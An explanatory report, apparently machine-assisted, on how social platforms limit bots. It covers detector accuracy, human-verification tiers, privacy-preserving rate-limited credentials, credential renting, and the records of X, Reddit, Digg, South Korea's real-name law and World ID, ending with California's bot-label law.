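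Bot detectors can also score well in tests. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* tried several on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. It measured them by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen bot more suspicious than a randomly chosen person; guessing scores 0.5. A detector that used only account history, such as age and follower counts, scored 0.977. One that used simple text features, such as length and number of links, scored 0.830.

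The study then rewrote the bots' posts to contain about as many links, hashtags and mentions as people's posts. On the part of the data used for this test, the text detector's score fell from 0.842 to 0.785. Shifting the measured features directly towards human values instead lowered the score to 0.466, worse than guessing. The account-history detector was essentially unaffected. A modern text detector examines far more than links and hashtags, so these results don't show how one would perform.

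The 0.977 probably overstates how well the detector would work on a platform today. The people in the sample are unusual because 46% of them had Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, and they had gained an average of 741 followers a day. So the detector partly learned to tell well-known people from bots, which is easier than telling ordinary people from bots. The badge is also a weaker clue now that anyone can pay for one on X. In addition, reviewers decided which accounts were bots by looking at their profiles, and the detector uses much of the same information. If a bot's profile fooled the reviewers, the test counts the detector as correct when it makes the same mistake.

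The share of accounts that are bots matters even more. At its standard setting, the account-history detector caught 89% of the bots, and 93% of the accounts it flagged were bots. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the people. If 5% of a platform's 10,000 accounts were bots, a detector with the same error rates would flag about 445 of the 500 bots and about 475 of the 9,500 people, so more than half of the flagged accounts would belong to people. A platform can demand stronger evidence before flagging an account, but it will then miss more bots.

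404 Media reports that Pangram's text detector, by the company's own estimate, has a far lower false positive rate of about one in 10,000. If so, false positives explain almost none of the text it flags as AI-generated on LinkedIn. Pangram collects data from users of its browser extension and regards the amount of AI content they see as a lower bound, because people who install a detector are more likely to block accounts that post AI text. But even a perfect text detector could not show whether a person or a program posted the text.

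Operators can also adapt. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research from 2019 to 2024. Some studies reported more than 98% detection accuracy on particular benchmarks, while another found that up to 29.6% of bots enhanced with language models evaded detection. These figures come from different tests, and the bots used models much weaker than today's. Xiong and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage because they can easily vary their posts, see which ones get through and reuse what works on other platforms. Defenders have to check what they flag, work quickly and avoid losing users' trust through false positives. Benchmarks don't measure how attackers adapt, because the bots in them stay the same as detectors improve.

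## How can a service give verified people a higher limit?

A platform can keep the posting limit low for everyone and raise it for accounts that pass a human-verification check, so it doesn't have to guess from an account's posts whether a person runs it. How well this verified-human tier works depends on the check, and the checks now in use establish quite different things.

### Five things a check can establish

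| What the check establishes | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can pay | Subscription | How many other accounts the same person pays for |
| Someone holds a device or phone number | SMS code, passkey | How many numbers, devices or accounts they have |
| Someone is alive and present | X's liveness check | Whether they have passed for other accounts, and who posts afterwards |
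| The user is a particular legal person | Government ID | Whether they have another account, unless the platform compares records |
| The user is a person with no second account | World ID | Whether that person writes the posts |

A payment makes accounts more expensive but doesn't limit how many an operator can buy. If a subscription costs $3 a month, the operator with 200 accounts in the earlier example would pay $20 a day for subscriptions, on top of $2 for the accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes payment as an insufficient barrier to the most profitable kinds of abuse, and adds that people can use virtual cards to get round a check that requires only a valid credit card.

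An SMS code shows that someone can receive messages at a number, which costs an operator on X about ten cents. A passkey is a cryptographic key that a phone or computer uses only after someone unlocks it, typically with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. Reddit considers passkeys a good starting point for checking accounts that behave suspiciously, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. Passkeys don't require ID, but Reddit concedes they show only that "a human probably did something". One person can create passkeys for many accounts.

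X's liveness check, introduced in October 2026, asks for a selfie video or for Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint locks. Hutchinson reports that X will soon also accept a hand wave in front of the camera. With Face ID, an app receives only confirmation that the face matches one stored on the phone, so this option is closer to a passkey. A selfie video gives X a face that it could compare with those from other accounts, but a liveness check doesn't require that comparison. Without it, one person who needed a minute per check could complete it for 200 accounts in under three and a half hours. Software may also be able to pass. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI was getting better at faking selfies and live video.

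X sends the check only to accounts that its systems flag for "unusual or automated-looking activity", according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). A bot that posts once a day and looks ordinary may never receive it. If X flags a bot, its operator can pass the check themselves and then let the software resume posting.

A government ID check can enforce one account per person if the platform records each ID, rejects repeats, and recognises when a passport and a driving licence belong to the same person. But the platform then knows who everyone is, which Adler and colleagues regard as more than it needs to confirm that there is a person behind an account. Checks that rely on images are also insecure, because malicious actors can buy photos of people holding up their passports. Reddit calls government ID services its "least preferred" option and says that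 countries such as the United Kingdom and Australia require it to use them.

World ID, which Reddit gives as an example of a service it might use, relies on people's physical traits instead of their documents. In its strictest form, it scans a person's irises and refuses to enrol anyone already enrolled. A platform that accepts a World ID can learn that a user is a unique person without learning who they are.

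A cap per account becomes a cap per person only if the service checks that nobody verifies a second account. If someone can pass a check for *m* accounts and each account may post *k* times a day, that person's limit is *m* × *k* posts a day. With payments, phone numbers and liveness checks, *m* depends on the person's money and patience. Someone with 200 accounts that may each post 50 times a day can post 10,000 times a day. If the check allows only one account per person, the limit is 50, however much the person spends. Enforcing this requires something like the trusted authority in Douceur's result, because somebody has to keep track of who has already enrolled.

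### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues proposed a general design for such a check. A personhood credential is a digital credential that lets people prove to a website that they are human without revealing anything else about themselves. It has to meet two requirements:

- **One per person:** each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and has some way to limit the harm if people sell theirs or thieves steal them.
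- **Unlinkable pseudonyms:** nobody can trace what a holder does on one service or connect it with what they do on another, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

The issuer might be a government that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number. The government checks each person once, at enrolment. The holder can then use the credential on many services, returning to the issuer only for occasional renewals.

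Suppose Ana joins a forum that accepts these credentials. Her credential always produces the same pseudonym on that forum, so she can't open a second account or return under a new name after a ban. It produces a different pseudonym on another forum, and nobody can match the two.

The design relies on AI systems being unable to pass for a person offline or forge modern cryptography, neither of which they could do in 2024. An issuer that enrols people entirely online gives up the protection of an offline check.

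Each person can hold only one credential from each issuer, but can enrol with several issuers. If a platform accepts credentials from four issuers and allows 50 posts a day per credential, someone who enrols with all four can post 200 times a day. Adler and colleagues accept this because having several issuers gives people a choice and prevents any one issuer from gaining too much power. A person's total is still limited, but the platform has to account for the number of issuers when it sets the cap.

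Some parts of such a system existed in 2024. British Columbia had a Person Credential, and the European Union was working on digital wallets that protect privacy. Since then, engineers at Cloudflare, Google, Apple and Mozilla have designed or tested anonymous tokens that limit how often someone can use a service. Most of this work addresses the privacy requirement and leaves others to ensure that each person enrols only once.

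### A private cap, step by step

A platform can use cryptography to enforce a cap per person, say *k* = 50 posts a day, without keeping a record of everything each person posts. The method needs a pseudorandom function F. F always gives the same output for the same inputs, but its outputs look like unrelated random numbers to anyone who doesn't know the secret input.

1. Ana's phone creates a secret number *s*. The issuer checks that she has not enrolled before and signs *s* in a disguised form, so it never sees the number itself.
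2. When she writes her third post on day *e*, her phone computes the tag F(*s*, *e*, 3) and sends it with the post.
3. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Here the statement is that the tag comes from a secret signed by the issuer, today's date and some number *i* from 1 to 50.
4. The service checks the proof and looks for the tag among those it has already accepted that day. If the tag is new, the service stores it and publishes the post. If not, it rejects the post.

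Ana's secret therefore yields exactly 50 usable tags per day. She has several ways to attempt a 51st post, and they all fail:

- With *i* = 51, her phone can't produce a valid proof.
- With *i* = 17 again, it produces the same tag as before, and the service rejects the repeat.
- With a new secret, it has no signature from the issuer.
- With tomorrow's date, it produces a tag that the service won't accept until tomorrow.

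The next day *e* changes and Ana has 50 new tags, without having to contact the issuer.

The service can enforce the cap by checking for repeated tags, without counting Ana's posts. F(*s*, *e*, 3) and F(*s*, *e*, 4) look no more alike than tags from two strangers. If the service accepts 10,000 posts in a day, it can still infer that they came from at least 10,000/50 = 200 credentials.

The proof described here also hides *i*. If the service could see that a post was somebody's 47th of the day, it could rule out everyone who had posted fewer times. Teranishi, Furukawa and Sako pointed out this risk in *k-Times Anonymous Authentication* (2004), which introduced the idea of a limited number of anonymous uses.

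Posts on a social platform usually appear under a username, so anyone can link the posts from one account even if the tags hide the connection. The tags are more useful to someone with several accounts. Ana could post about her work under her own name and about her illness under another, and the two accounts would share one allowance of 50 without the platform learning that they belong to the same person.

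But she could publish 50 posts from 50 accounts and look like 50 people. To prevent this, the platform can replace the date with the specific activity it wants to limit and lower *k* to one. The tag F(*s*, *petition*, 1) lets each person sign a petition once, and F(*s*, *registration*, 1) lets each person open one account. These rules make it harder to fake support, in addition to the cap on posts, which limits how much one person can crowd out others.

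### How the service can identify someone who cheats

A service that checks every tag immediately can reject repeats. If several services compare their records only later, someone could use the same tag on two of them before either noticed. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a second value that reveals the identity of a user who reuses a tag.

The service sends a random number R, and the user's device replies with

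**E = P × f^R**

where P is the user's public key, which identifies them, and *f* is another pseudorandom value that depends on *s*, *e* and *i*. One reply doesn't reveal P because the service doesn't know *f*. If the user uses the same *i* twice in one period, the service has two replies with the same P and *f* but different values of R, and it can solve for both.

Ordinary arithmetic illustrates the principle. Suppose P = 20, *f* = 7, and the reply is P + R × *f*. The reply is 41 when R = 3 and 55 when R = 5. Neither reply alone is enough to find P, but together they give *f* = (55 − 41)/(5 − 3) = 7, and then P = 41 − 3 × 7 = 20.

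An honest user might also repeat a tag, for example after a device resets and loses its count, so Camenisch and colleagues offer a version that tolerates a set number of repeats before it reveals who the user is. They also note that everyone has to agree on the time. If a service accepted several versions of today's date, a user could get a fresh set of tags for each. If it gave one user a slightly different date from everyone else, it could recognise that user's tags later.

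### From a theoretical scheme to web standards

In Teranishi and colleagues' scheme, the limit applies to the whole life of the credential, whereas a daily cap needs a limit that renews. Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen (2006) provided one, but it allowed only one use per period. Proving that use takes about 1,400 exponentiations (the computationally intensive step in this kind of cryptography) when the chance of successful cheating is set at about one in a million. Camenisch and colleagues reduced that to 13 exponentiations for one use per period, or 35 for several, although each of these combines several bases.

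Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) compares several kinds of token. The established system, Privacy Pass, uses tokens that work once, so an issuer has to produce 50 tokens for someone who may post 50 times. With a newer design, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), the user obtains one credential and derives the tokens from it. Cloudflare's server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential good for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 single-use tokens of the faster existing type. Checking an ARC token took 0.74 milliseconds. For a million people who each post 50 times a day, that comes to

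1,000,000 × 50 × 0.00074 seconds = 37,000 seconds,

or about ten hours of processor time a day.

However, the working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, stopped work on ARC as a standard on 22 July 2026. According to the IETF's record for *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group could not find an attractive version whose tokens would remain unlinkable once quantum computers arrive.

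Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, had described the problem in May. In the notation used above, an ARC tag is

**tag = H(*e*) / (*s* + *i*)**

where H turns the period or other context into an element of a mathematical group. An ordinary computer can't feasibly work back from the tag to *s* + *i*, but a large quantum computer could. If one tag gives *s* + *i* = 900,003 and another gives 900,041, the two very probably come from the same person, because *i* never exceeds 50 and secrets are enormous random numbers. A platform that stored tags in 2026 could link them years later. Camenisch and colleagues' scheme uses a similar function and has the same weakness.

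Patton describes a possible repair that replaces this function with a random polynomial, but the computation grows with the total number of uses across all periods. A credential that allowed 50 posts a day for a year would need a polynomial for 50 × 365 = 18,250 uses. A platform could reduce this to about 1,500 by renewing credentials every month, but that would require more frequent contact with the issuer.

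Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) avoid the problem differently. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) describes a credential that holds a balance, such as 50 credits. To post, the user spends a credit, which makes the credential invalid, and the service returns a new one with 49. The service can check that the balance is sufficient without seeing the amount. It can also cut off an abusive user, without knowing who they are, by refusing to return a new credential. Patton expects ACT tokens to stay unlinkable even against a quantum computer, though an attacker with such a computer could forge credentials.

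In a Cloudflare demonstration, an AI agent receives three credits and spends one each time it fetches a pizzeria's menu. Schlesinger, in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, says that Cloudflare and Google are exploring using ACT to limit AI agents, and that Chrome and Firefox are considering similar technology for the web. Another proposal, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), would let websites accept useful bots within a rate limit without tying each request to a particular sender.

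These protocols limit the use of a credential, but they don't establish that its user is a unique person. The limit per person is only as reliable as the issuer's check. PACT, a design that Mozilla, Cloudflare, Chrome and others began to sketch in May 2026, shows this difference especially clearly. In Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), any website can vouch for users who have something scarce, such as a subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing. The user's browser exchanges this endorsement for a credential that other sites accept without learning who vouched for the user.

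Mozilla counts phone numbers and email addresses as "naturally scarce", while Adler and colleagues say that neither is scarce enough to show that two users are different people. Adler and colleagues are right about an operator who wants to pose as many people, because a phone number costs only ten cents. Mozilla has the more modest aim of limiting visitors who make far more requests than a person could, and for that it may be enough that each extra identity costs something.

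PACT's privacy also makes a verified-human tier harder to run. Because a site can't see who vouched for a new user, it has to give everyone the same initial limit, and Mozilla says that in practice this means a limit suited to the weakest check the site accepts. If a site accepts both a personhood credential and a phone number, it can't start credential holders at 200 posts a day without giving the same limit to every account a bot operator opens with a ten-cent phone number. The site could raise limits later for users who behave well, but bots could also behave well until their limits rise. A platform that wants a higher limit for unique people would have to handle their credentials separately.

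### Lending and renting a credential

Even a perfect check can't stop a verified person from letting someone or something else post for them. Damgård and colleagues describe a user who "clones" himself by giving a copy of his secret keys to another person, so that two people share one registration. They gain little under a per-person cap, because both copies of the keys produce the same 50 tags. ACT is stricter, because once either copy spends the credential, the other stops working. Both protections stop people from multiplying an allowance, but not from handing it over to someone else.

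Mozilla treats handing over a credential as legitimate when the recipient is the user's own AI agent. The user remains accountable for what the agent does, and a site need not give the agent any more access than it would give the user. This works well against crowding out, since Ana and her agent together still have only 50 posts a day. But readers can't tell whether she or the agent wrote a post, because the attached proof shows only that a person's credential was used.

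An operator could also rent credentials from strangers. The people would enrol honestly, pass every check and then let the operator's software post for them. The operator's daily cost becomes

**daily cost = (V/k) × p + V × g**

where V is the number of posts per day, *k* is the cap per person, *p* is the daily payment to each recruit and *g* is the cost of the text for one post. For 10,000 posts a day under a cap of 50, the operator needs 200 people. If each accepts a dollar a day, the total is $201.40, compared with $3.40 for the same posts from ten-cent accounts. At the 2022 price of 5 cents per fake comment, a seller would still make a profit unless recruits asked for about $2.50 a day.

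A higher limit for verified people also makes each recruit more useful. If the cap is 500 instead of 50, the operator needs 20 people instead of 200 for the same number of posts, and at a dollar each the daily payments fall from $200 to $20. A platform that sets its verified cap high enough for its heaviest human posters therefore lowers the cost of renting. A higher cap doesn't make it cheaper to fake support from many people, though. If each person may have only one account, getting 500 accounts to support a petition takes 500 recruits, however high the cap is.

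The size of *p* depends on what a recruit gives up. Someone who never posts loses nothing by renting out an allowance of 50 posts a day, and most people on X never post. An operator can also recruit wherever people accept the lowest payment, as it can with phone numbers. Expiry dates and repeated checks, which Adler and colleagues recommend, work better against theft than against renting, because a paid recruit can pass the check again.

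Recruits who rent out their credentials have more to lose if the platform can ban them permanently. An operator can replace a banned ten-cent account at once, but a banned recruit can't get a second credential from the same issuer, so they may want more than a dollar a day. To enforce the ban, the platform has to recognise the recruit when they return, which it can do if each credential always produces the same pseudonym there. If the platform uses only unlinkable tags, it can delete the spam it finds but can't tell which person to ban. However, a fixed pseudonym also lets the platform link everything an honest user posts there, including posts from accounts they wanted to keep apart.

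## Have human checks and paid tiers kept bots out?

Four kinds of barrier have been tried on a large scale. X charges for a subscription, Reddit questions accounts that look automated, South Korea made large websites identify everyone who posted, and World ID tries to enrol each person only once. There is no good public evidence that any of them kept bots out, but they raised the price of an account by very different amounts, and some were easy for bot operators to bypass.

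### Buying a way past X's cap

Twitter began selling its blue checkmark in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. Until then it had verified selected accounts itself, using evidence such as institutional email addresses. The paid version required no proof of identity. Someone soon bought a checkmark for an account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. The post went viral among patients and healthcare providers.

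A checkmark on X costs $8 a month and requires an account that has been active for 30 days, according to Malwarebytes' *EU fines X $140m*. Subscriptions started at $3 a month in July 2026, according to the European consumer group BEUC (2026).

Subscribers are exempt from the cap on free accounts. Suppose they can still post 2,400 times a day, the old limit for everyone. An operator who wants 10,000 posts a day then needs five subscriptions, which cost

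5 × $8 / 30 = $1.33 a day.

Making the same posts from 200 free accounts would cost $2 a day if each account costs ten cents and lasts ten days, so paying X would be slightly cheaper than evading its cap. If X also removed the paying accounts after ten days, the operator would lose most of each month's fee but still spend only about $4 a day.

The 30-day wait adds little to an operator's costs. If fake accounts on X last 16 days on average, as estimated earlier, about 15% survive for 30 days. An operator would have to register six or seven accounts to get one that is old enough, which would cost about 65 cents.

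Paid checkmarks cost much more for an operator who wants to look like many people, because each account needs its own subscription. Five hundred such accounts cost $4,000 a month, however little each one posts.

### Did fake activity fall after X began to charge?

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, compared English-language posts from before and after Musk's purchase, up to June 2023. They sampled posts in five-minute slices, collecting about 4.7 million posts from 3.1 million accounts. They used three methods to find coordinated accounts, looking separately for those that used the same three or more hashtags in the same order, those that reposted unusually similar sets of posts, and those that were active at the same times. Each method found between 4,000 and 5,000 accounts, and none showed a significant change in the accounts' rate of posting after the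 purchase.

Hickey and colleagues also used Botometer, a program that scores how automated an account looks. A random 100 accounts from after the purchase scored significantly higher than 100 from before. The difference was not significant when the researchers instead picked accounts through random posts, which gives more weight to accounts that post often. There may have been more bots without bots writing a larger share of the posts. Posts with "cashtags" such as $ETH, which cryptocurrency spammers often use, had been declining before the purchase and rose after it.

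These results are good evidence that Musk had not kept his promise to "defeat the spam bots" by the middle of 2023. They are much weaker evidence about the fee's effect. X had lost much of its trust and safety staff in the same months, which could have cancelled out any benefit, and the study doesn't compare paying accounts with free ones. Some of the coordinated accounts may also have belonged to real campaigners or fans, since the largest groups posted about the war in Tigray and one smaller group about the Korean band BTS. Most importantly, a free account could still post 2,400 times a day in 2023, so a spammer had no need to subscribe.

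Some bots subscribed to X anyway. Sherwood News reports that Yang and colleagues studied 1,420 accounts with AI-generated faces as profile pictures and found that more than 40, about 3%, wrote with ChatGPT and had a blue checkmark. X shares revenue with subscribers whose posts attract engagement, and people who run such accounts have boasted of earning hundreds of dollars a month. These boasts are poor evidence of income, but even $50 a month would cover the $8 subscription several times over.

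Others pay for attention. Reset Tech tracked a pro-Kremlin network of 530 accounts that used checkmarks and trending hashtags to make its posts more visible. The network published at least 16,000 posts in six languages between June and October 2024, or about 30 per account. Accounts that post so seldom have no use for a higher posting limit, so in terms of the exposure identity, the network was buying more views per post.

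If all 530 accounts had subscribed for the full five months at $8 a month, they would have cost $21,200, or roughly $1.30 a post. That is far more than the 5 cents a fake comment cost in 2022, but a government could easily afford it.

BEUC complains that nearly all the accounts promoting dubious investments in X's main feed have the paid checkmark, though this is an impression from scrolling through the feed. It also complains that the fee is tiny compared with what a successful scam can earn. This is hard to dispute, because $500 from one victim would cover more than five years of subscription.

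### Operators whose accounts earn very little

The best argument for a fee is that not every operator makes that much per account. When NATO's researchers bought fake engagement in autumn 2025, they paid about €252 for activity from more than 30,000 accounts, or less than one cent per account. If each account had needed an $8 monthly subscription (about €7), the sellers would have owed about €210,000 a month and needed more than 800 orders of that size each month to cover it.

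So a fee could put the cheapest part of the market out of business, but only if unpaid accounts can't do anything useful. On X, free accounts can still post, and sellers of fake likes don't even need accounts that can post. Charging everyone would stop these sellers, but it would also drive away a great many ordinary users.

### The European Commission's decision

The European Commission considered the narrower question of whether X deceived people by calling a paid badge "verified". In preliminary findings in July 2024, it said that users could no longer judge whether an account was authentic, since anyone could subscribe. It also cited evidence that "motivated malicious actors" were abusing the badge, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X’s verified accounts ‘deceive users’*.

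On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* attributes €45 million of the fine to the checkmark. The rest was for X's inadequate advertising archive and for obstructing researchers, according to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026).

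X paid the fine by March 2026 but is contesting it in court. By July it had renamed its "verified" users "premium", and the Commission had accepted its plan for the other changes (AFP, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026). In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case at the EU's General Court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

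The new name describes more accurately what the badge means, but it doesn't make the badge harder for a bot to buy. The Commission did not rule on whether a fee reduces automated posting.

### Reddit questions the accounts it suspects

Reddit charges nothing and checks few accounts. On 25 March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that permitted bots would carry an "[App]" label and that accounts that seem automated might have to show that a person runs them. He said such checks would be "rare", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail.

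Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two versions of the label. Bots built on Reddit's developer platform appear as "Developer Platform App", and other bots that register or that Reddit identifies appear as "App". Reddit encourages people to keep their automation in a separate account. Otherwise, someone who uses a script to help moderate a forum might get the label on their personal account, even if they write all their comments themselves.

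Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* reports that how quickly an account tries to write is one of the signs Reddit looks for. That should catch careless bots, but it probably would not have caught the accounts in the Zurich experiment, which commented about once a day after a delay of about 15 minutes. Reddit also has no sitewide rule against AI-written posts by real people, so someone who pastes in a language model's replies all day can honestly pass the human verification check.

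Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day. PPC Land (2026) first presented this as part of the new programme, then corrected its article to say that Reddit had long been removing accounts at this rate. The figure is therefore not evidence that the programme worked.

Nor does it show how many bots are on Reddit. Suppose new bots arrive as fast as Reddit removes them. Then

**bots present at any time = removals per day × average lifetime in days.**

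Reddit's figure of 100,000 bot removals a day doesn't show how many bots are active at any moment. That number would be a million if the bots last ten days on average, or about 4,200 if they last an hour. The company says it often removes accounts before anyone sees their posts, which suggests that many have short lives, but the count leaves out bots it never finds. It would also help to know how many accounts Reddit has asked to prove they are human and how many failed, but the published figures include neither.

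Reddit's figures on spam views come closer to measuring what users experience. PPC Land (2026) reports that, according to Huffman, Reddit blocked "up to" 23 million spam views a day in June 2026, a figure that may describe the busiest days. In July the company added that users were seeing 20% less spam. Social Media Today reports this as a fall from the year before, while Engadget reports it as a comparison of January to March 2026 with the previous three months.

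If Engadget is right, the human checks can hardly have caused the fall, because Huffman announced them only a week before that period ended. If Social Media Today is right, the checks might have contributed, but so might the language models Reddit now uses to find coordinated accounts.

In November 2026, seven months after the programme began, upvotes on Reddit were on sale for 2 cents each, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). The article estimates that 20 upvotes, costing 40 cents, would lift a planted post into the range that chatbots tend to quote. Each vote has to come from a different account, so accounts evidently remain cheap enough for sellers to rent them out at 2 cents a time. However, this is only one seller's list price, and Reddit revokes fake votes in bulk, so buyers may not keep what they pay for.

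The removal count may soon get even harder to interpret. Reddit plans to make people log in to read the site, partly to stop automated scraping, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). Programs that only read Reddit would then need accounts too, so removals could rise even if spam didn't.

### Digg's two months

Digg is a small site and an old rival of Reddit. Its founder, Kevin Rose, and the Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought it in 2025 and opened it to the public in January 2026. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote in a letter to users quoted by 9to5Mac that spammers had immediately noticed that links from Digg still carried weight with Google.

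Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts, using its own tools and those of outside vendors, according to Chowdhry in *Digg*. But bots kept manipulating posts, comments and votes, and in March the company closed the site and laid off much of its staff. Digg had banned fewer accounts in two months than Reddit removes in a day. The number of bots per real user probably matters more, and Digg had few real users to begin with.

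As well as blaming bots, Digg said it had not found "the right product-market fit", the Daily Dot reports, and had underestimated people's loyalty to the communities they already belonged to. A company that has struggled to attract users has an obvious reason to blame bots, though Digg gave both explanations in its letter.

For several months before January, people had to pay for early access to the new Digg, according to PC Gamer (2026). Mezzell dates the flood of spam from the launch of the beta, which fits the argument that a fee keeps out operators whose accounts earn little. But the paid version also had a smaller audience, so spammers had less reason to target it, and one site's experience isn't enough to separate the two effects.

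### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea went much further than any of these companies. From July 2007, the law required the country's largest websites to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post, and in 2009 the government extended the rule to sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. People typically entered their name and resident registration number, which every citizen has, and could then post under a nickname. The main purpose was to reduce abuse and defamation rather than to stop bots.

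The government's own figures showed only a small drop in abuse. The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of messages in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008. Daegon Cho, then at Carnegie Mellon University, found a clearer effect in a 2011 analysis of online postings. Swearing and other antisocial expressions became less common overall, while the number of people taking part fell only briefly. The rule most affected people who commented only once or twice, and hardly changed the behavior of heavy commenters.

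Both findings can be true, because people can stop swearing and still be abusive. Neither comes from an experiment. The rule applied to all the large sites at once, so there was no similar group of sites to compare them with, and 2008 was a year of mass protests and bitter arguments online.

The rule also had an obvious weakness, because anyone who knew another person's name and registration number could pass as them. In July 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two services run by the same company, in a country of about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted registration numbers. It isn't clear how many of the registration numbers the hackers could decrypt. But every such leak adds to the supply of identities that an operator can use, so a rule that makes more websites check these numbers can lower the price of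 a false identity.

In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down as a violation of free speech. The judges found no clear sign that it had reduced illegal posts. They also noted that users had moved to foreign websites and considered the risk of data leaks.

South Korea's identity-check rule did not stop covert campaigns by the country's own intelligence service. Prosecutors said in 2013 that its agents had spread more than 1.2 million political tweets before the 2012 presidential election, most of them copies that software had reposted. The rule did not cover Twitter because it was a foreign service. The agency also recruited people, who could pass an identity check by using their own names and numbers. Its internal inquiry found in 2017 that it had organised civilians into as many as 30 teams to post comments between 2009 and 2012, mostly while the rule was in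 force.

### The trade in World IDs

World ID comes from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. It uses a device called the Orb to scan people's irises. By May 2025 about 12 million people had enrolled, or about 0.15% of the world's population, so a platform could not yet require a World ID without excluding almost everybody.

A black market in verified accounts appeared before the official launch in July 2023. That May, sellers in China were offering accounts for around $30 or less, apparently using the irises of people in poorer countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. The company acknowledged several hundred cases in which one person had paid or persuaded another to have their eyes scanned, and the credential had gone to the first person's phone. In 2024, police in Singapore were investigating seven people over the trade in accounts.

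The iris scan worked as designed in these cases, since each credential corresponded to a different pair of eyes, but it could not ensure that the person scanned kept the credential. These cases are part of the trade in lent and rented credentials described in the previous section, which began almost as soon as there were credentials to sell.

Buyers in 2023 were mainly paying for the tokens they expected to receive, because people who enrolled could claim free cryptocurrency. An operator who wanted the accounts for posting might have to pay more or less than $30.

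Tools for Humanity has since made a purchased World ID less reliable. The original owner can return to an Orb and recover the ID, which cuts off the buyer. An app can also ask for a selfie, which the phone compares with the picture taken at enrolment. A buyer whose face doesn't match has to keep the seller available, which probably costs more than buying the ID once.

None of this shows how World ID would affect bots on a social platform. In March 2026 Reddit was still considering it, although Huffman wrote that the internet needs "verification solutions like this".

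### What each barrier added to the price of an account

| Barrier | Cost to an operator | Evidence about bots |
|---|---|---|
| X's subscription | $3 to $8 a month per account, but free accounts can still post | One observational study that could not isolate the fee, and several groups of bots that paid |
| Reddit's checks on suspicion | Unknown, and nothing for accounts that Reddit does not suspect | The company's own counts, with no comparison that isolates the checks |
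| South Korea's real-name rule | Unknown; a stolen name and number could be enough | Two before-and-after measurements of abusive language, none of bots |
| World ID | About $30 for a purchased credential in 2023 | Sellers' prices and several hundred acknowledged cases, but no results from a social platform |

On these figures, World ID raised the price most. Two hundred credentials at $30 each would cost $6,000, compared with $20 for 200 phone-verified accounts on X. The credentials would also be harder to replace after a ban. But the $30 price is old and comes from a small market, where buyers wanted the credentials for something other than posting.

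The best measurements of any change in behaviour come from South Korea, but they concern rude people rather than bots. The evidence on X's fee is more relevant to bots, but it comes from a period when bot operators had no need to pay. They have had a reason to pay since May 2026, when X cut the free allowance, so the comparison of paying and free accounts proposed earlier would test the fee as well as the cap.

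Reddit could test its checks more directly. It could choose at random which suspect accounts to question, leave the others alone for a few weeks, and compare how much spam the two groups post. It could also buy accounts and votes from the sellers every month and record the price and how long they last, much as the researchers in Cambridge and Riga have done. If the checks work, prices should rise and the accounts and votes should last less time.

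## What do bot-label laws require, and have they been enforced?

A bot-label law requires automated accounts to identify themselves but does not limit how much they post. California's SB 1001, which took effect in July 2019, was the first such law in the United States, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri* (2018). It applies only to certain kinds of deception about sales and votes, and nobody appears to have enforced it. The European Union has had a broader rule since August 2026.

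### What SB 1001 prohibits

The statute is short, and the legal reference site Legalfina reproduces all of it. Someone breaks the law only if they do all of the following:

1. They use a bot, meaning an automated online account "all or substantially all" of whose actions or posts "are not the result of a person".
2. The bot communicates or interacts online with a person in California.
3. They intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
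4. They do this to deceive the person knowingly about the content of the communication.
5. Their aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Anyone who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. The disclosure has to be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot interacts with. A line in the bot's profile might not be enough if most people see only its replies.

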